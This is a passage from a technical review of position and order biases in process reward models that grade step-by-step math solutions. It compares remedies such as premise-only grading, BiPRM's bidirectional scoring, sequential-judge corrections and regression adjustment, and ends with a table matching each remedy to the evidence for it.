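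Some of the improvement also comes from the program that follows the links. In flawed solutions to school problems, removing irrelevant steps raised GPT-4o's accuracy on steps that inherit a mistake from 13.2% to 44.9%, but raised its accuracy on the original mistakes only from 48.2% to 55.1%.

Order could still affect which premises the model finds, since it reads all the earlier steps in sequence and might overlook distant ones. Asking about each pair of steps separately would avoid this, but a trace of 30 steps has 435 pairs. Asking this way also lowered GPT-4o's F1 for finding premises from 91.5 to 85.6 on sound solutions to school problems, partly because the model counted indirect dependencies as direct ones.

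Fang and colleagues argue that finding minimal premises is too fragile for loosely written solutions. On competition problems, their method of using separate calls with all the earlier text scored 55.0, 72.7 and 75.2 with three sizes of Qwen2.5, compared with 43.3, 66.5 and 66.5 for PARC. They took the PARC figures from its developers' public reply to reviewers, so differences in prompts may account for part of the gap. The results with reference premises also suggest that fragile extraction isn't the only reason for PARC's lower scores. For now, the more accurate of the two methods offers less protection against order effects.

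### Reading the trace in both directions

Neither method changes the place of a step in a strict chain. BiPRM, which Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, developed, does so by ignoring the dependencies. It scores the trace once in its normal order and once with the steps reversed, then averages the two scores for each step:

rₜ = ½ [f(question, s₁, …, sₜ) + f(question, sₙ, …, sₜ)]

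Across the forward and reversed passes, every step has the same average place, (n + 1) / 2, because step t is in place t on the forward pass and place n + 1 − t on the reversed one. If both passes lower scores by the same amount per place, averaging the two scores completely cancels the differences due to order, even in a strict chain. The method's developers don't discuss this property.

Averaging doesn't cancel other patterns. Suppose a PRM takes 0.2 off whichever step comes last. Averaging moves half of that penalty to the first step, so the first and last steps each lose 0.1. Averaging would also leave a preference for both ends over the middle unchanged.

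Zhang and colleagues trained BiPRMs and ordinary PRMs from three base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using Math-Shepherd's labels. They then used each PRM to choose the best of up to 128 solutions, scoring each solution by its lowest step score. BiPRMs chose correct answers more often than ordinary PRMs in all 54 combinations of base model, training method, solution source and problem set. The average gain was about 3 percentage points for each base model, and the largest gain was from 25.1% to 33.1%.

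The reversed score was worse than the forward score in 9 of 12 comparisons when used alone, but combining the two always helped. The experiment doesn't show whether this gain came from cancelling position effects, averaging two noisy scores, or using the information in later steps. The solutions averaged only about three steps, which left little room for position effects. The developers say the second pass adds no delay if it runs in parallel, but it still doubles the computation.

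Later steps can be useful evidence about earlier ones. In the developers' example, a solution guesses a formula in its second step and proves it in its third, so a forward PRM has to score the guess before the proof appears.

In the reversed pass, the grader scores the first step after seeing every later step, including the final answer, so hindsight can also affect the score. The grader can mark down a sound first step because the solution later goes wrong, or mark up a faulty one because the answer happens to be right.

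An example that Zhang and colleagues present as a success seems to show this. Two solutions to a problem about french fries both calculate in their third step that Griffin has 9 left. BiPRM scores this step 3.19 in the solution that ends correctly and −1.50 in the one that goes wrong two steps later. Wording may explain some of the difference, because an ordinary PRM also scored the step lower in the second solution (−2.69, against −1.50 in the first). The two PRMs use different scales, so their scores are not directly comparable.

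Hindsight does little harm when a grader chooses between finished solutions, because only the answer counts. It is more harmful when the grader has to locate an error or reward individual steps in training. Zhang and colleagues tested neither of these uses.

### Correcting human scores with a model

Another approach leaves the grading alone and adjusts the scores afterwards. The best-developed version comes from research on people who score a sequence of candidates, such as judges at a skating competition. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, assume that a judge compares each new item only with those already seen. The score of item t is then

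yₜ = rₜ / (t + 1) + noise

where rₜ is the item's rank among the first t items, counted from the worst. The first item always gets about ½, because the judge has nothing to compare it with. Wang and Pananjady prove that this is the best guess a judge can make about an item's final standing, if all orders are equally likely and the aim is to minimise squared error.

They tested the idea on online workers who saw circles one at a time and placed each in one of ten size bands relative to the whole set. In the first experiment, 240 workers saw five circles, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. Scores for different sizes were close together at the start of a sequence and spread out later. In the second experiment, the same five large circles averaged 8.99 out of 10 after small circles and 6.78 after large ones.

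The third experiment showed the circles in the order smallest, third smallest, fourth smallest, largest, second smallest. Of the 25 workers who correctly remembered that the last circle was bigger than the first, 16 had still rated the two inconsistently with their sizes, so forgetting can't explain those ratings.

The correction works through the scores in sequence. For each one, it finds the rank that would best explain the score at that point and inserts the item there. The table applies it to the third experiment's order, with the scores that the formula predicts:

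| Place | True rank by size | Predicted score | Rank from raw scores | Rank after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.80 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 2 |

The last score, 0.33, equals 2/6, so the method inserts that circle in second place and recovers the true order.

Real judges usually start with expectations. An extended version of the method treats these as n₀ imaginary items seen beforehand, which changes the formula to rₜ / (n₀ + t + 1). A larger n₀ makes the correction smaller. On the data from the 240 workers, the raw scores already gave a good ranking and the method overcorrected, especially with a small n₀. It helped in the second experiment with an n₀ of 5 or 10, and in the third with various values. Wang and Pananjady recommend it as an additional check, not as a replacement for the raw scores.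 The method also ignores any influence from scores the judge has already given.

The method suits a critic that scores many separate traces in one session better than it suits a step grader. It produces a ranking, but a step grader has to identify which steps are wrong, and a sound trace has no wrong steps. Suppose a PRM correctly gives four sound steps 0.9 each. The correction with no prior places each new step above all the earlier ones, because 0.9 is closest to the top rank every time. Four equal scores would then become a ranking based entirely on the steps' positions in the trace.

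A trained PRM also has less need to infer its scale from the trace it is grading. In the model's terms, its n₀ is very large, so it needs little correction of this kind.

### Regression adjustment for position

Regression can estimate the effect of each place directly. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, in which workers rated AI responses, used it to adjust 12,640 ratings from the fixed-order wave with the help of 48,205 from the random-order wave. Its regression has the form

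rating = α + β × random + γₖ + δₖ × random

where "random" is 1 for the random wave and 0 for the fixed one, and k is the place. In the random wave, every kind of response can appear in every place, so γₖ + δₖ estimates the effect of place alone. In the fixed wave, γₖ may also include differences between the responses that tended to appear there. Removing γₖ on its own could therefore remove real differences in quality.

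The adjustment made little difference to the main result, how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Pooling the raw ratings gave a slope of −0.269 in log-odds for each tenfold increase in task length, and pooling after adjustment gave −0.263. Separately, the slope was −0.361 in the fixed wave and −0.243 in the random wave.

A cut-off can distort such a correction. The workers gave whole-number ratings, and a response counted as a success at 7 or above. Lowering every rating at one position by 0.1 would turn all the 7s there into failures, while raising them by 0.1 would change nothing. The same could happen with a critic's whole-number scores, so a developer should choose the cut-off again after adjusting them.

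### What data a correction for step scores would need

The simplest correction, which averages the PRM's scores at each position in ordinary traces and subtracts the trend, can hide real errors because late steps may be wrong more often. Suppose a PRM with no position bias gives every sound step 0.95 and every wrong step 0.35. If 5% of early steps and 40% of late ones are wrong, its average score falls from 0.92 to 0.71. Adding 0.21 to the late scores to remove the trend would raise the wrong steps to 0.56, so a cut-off of 0.5 would no longer catch them.

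To separate place from difficulty, the same step has to appear in several places, with its wording, its premises and its correctness unchanged. For step i in order k, a basic model would be

rᵢₖ = qᵢ + p(place) + d × distance + v × neighbour + noise

Here qᵢ is a separate constant for each step that absorbs the step's difficulty. The other terms account for the step's position, the distance back to its furthest premise, and whether the previous step is right or wrong. The estimate of p therefore depends only on changes in the same step's score. Researchers would have to fit the model separately for sound and faulty steps, test it on new problems, and repeat the work for each PRM.

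Strict chains add nothing to such a dataset because their steps cannot be reordered. Traces with parallel branches are useful, but they can leave the last step fixed. In the ten orders of the earlier example, C is always sixth and last, so no analysis of those orders can separate the effect of coming last from the properties of C. This is a problem because unusually low scores on the final step are the clearest positional pattern in existing PRMs. Questions with several independent parts would help, because any part could come last.

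The amount of data needed is manageable. If the difference in a step's score between two orders has a standard deviation of 0.15, about 440 swapped pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.02. It is harder to write traces that read naturally in every order, which is necessary because clumsy transitions could also change the scores and be mistaken for an effect of position.

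### Which remedy addresses which route

| How order enters | Remedies that address it | Evidence on step graders |
|---|---|---|
| Place of a step in the trace | Separate calls with only the step's premises; reading in both directions; regression on steps that can move | The first two kinds of check usually find more errors, and BiPRM chooses better answers. Nobody has tested whether the same error becomes equally easy to catch in every place. |
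| Order of independent steps | Premises in a fixed order; averaging over valid orders | Reordering made four of five PRMs in *EST-PRM* worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Combining a PRM with a critic detected a third of the reordered traces, but nobody has tested a correction. |
| Earlier verdicts | Separate calls that leave verdicts out; prompt warnings as a partial remedy | No experiment has changed a step verdict while keeping the steps fixed. The evidence comes from judges of whole answers and other items. |
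| Later steps and the final answer | Hiding them until the grader has scored the step | Critics that received the correct answer missed fewer errors but placed more of them too late. BiPRM uses later steps on purpose. |
| Position patterns in training labels | Filtered labels; training on pairs of candidate steps that stand in the same place | PRMs with filtered labels gave their lowest score to the final step less often, though that pattern may reflect outcome prediction. |
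| Order of candidates or criteria | Swaps and Latin squares | Most tests used whole answers. Judges of formal proofs showed a bias towards the first proof. |
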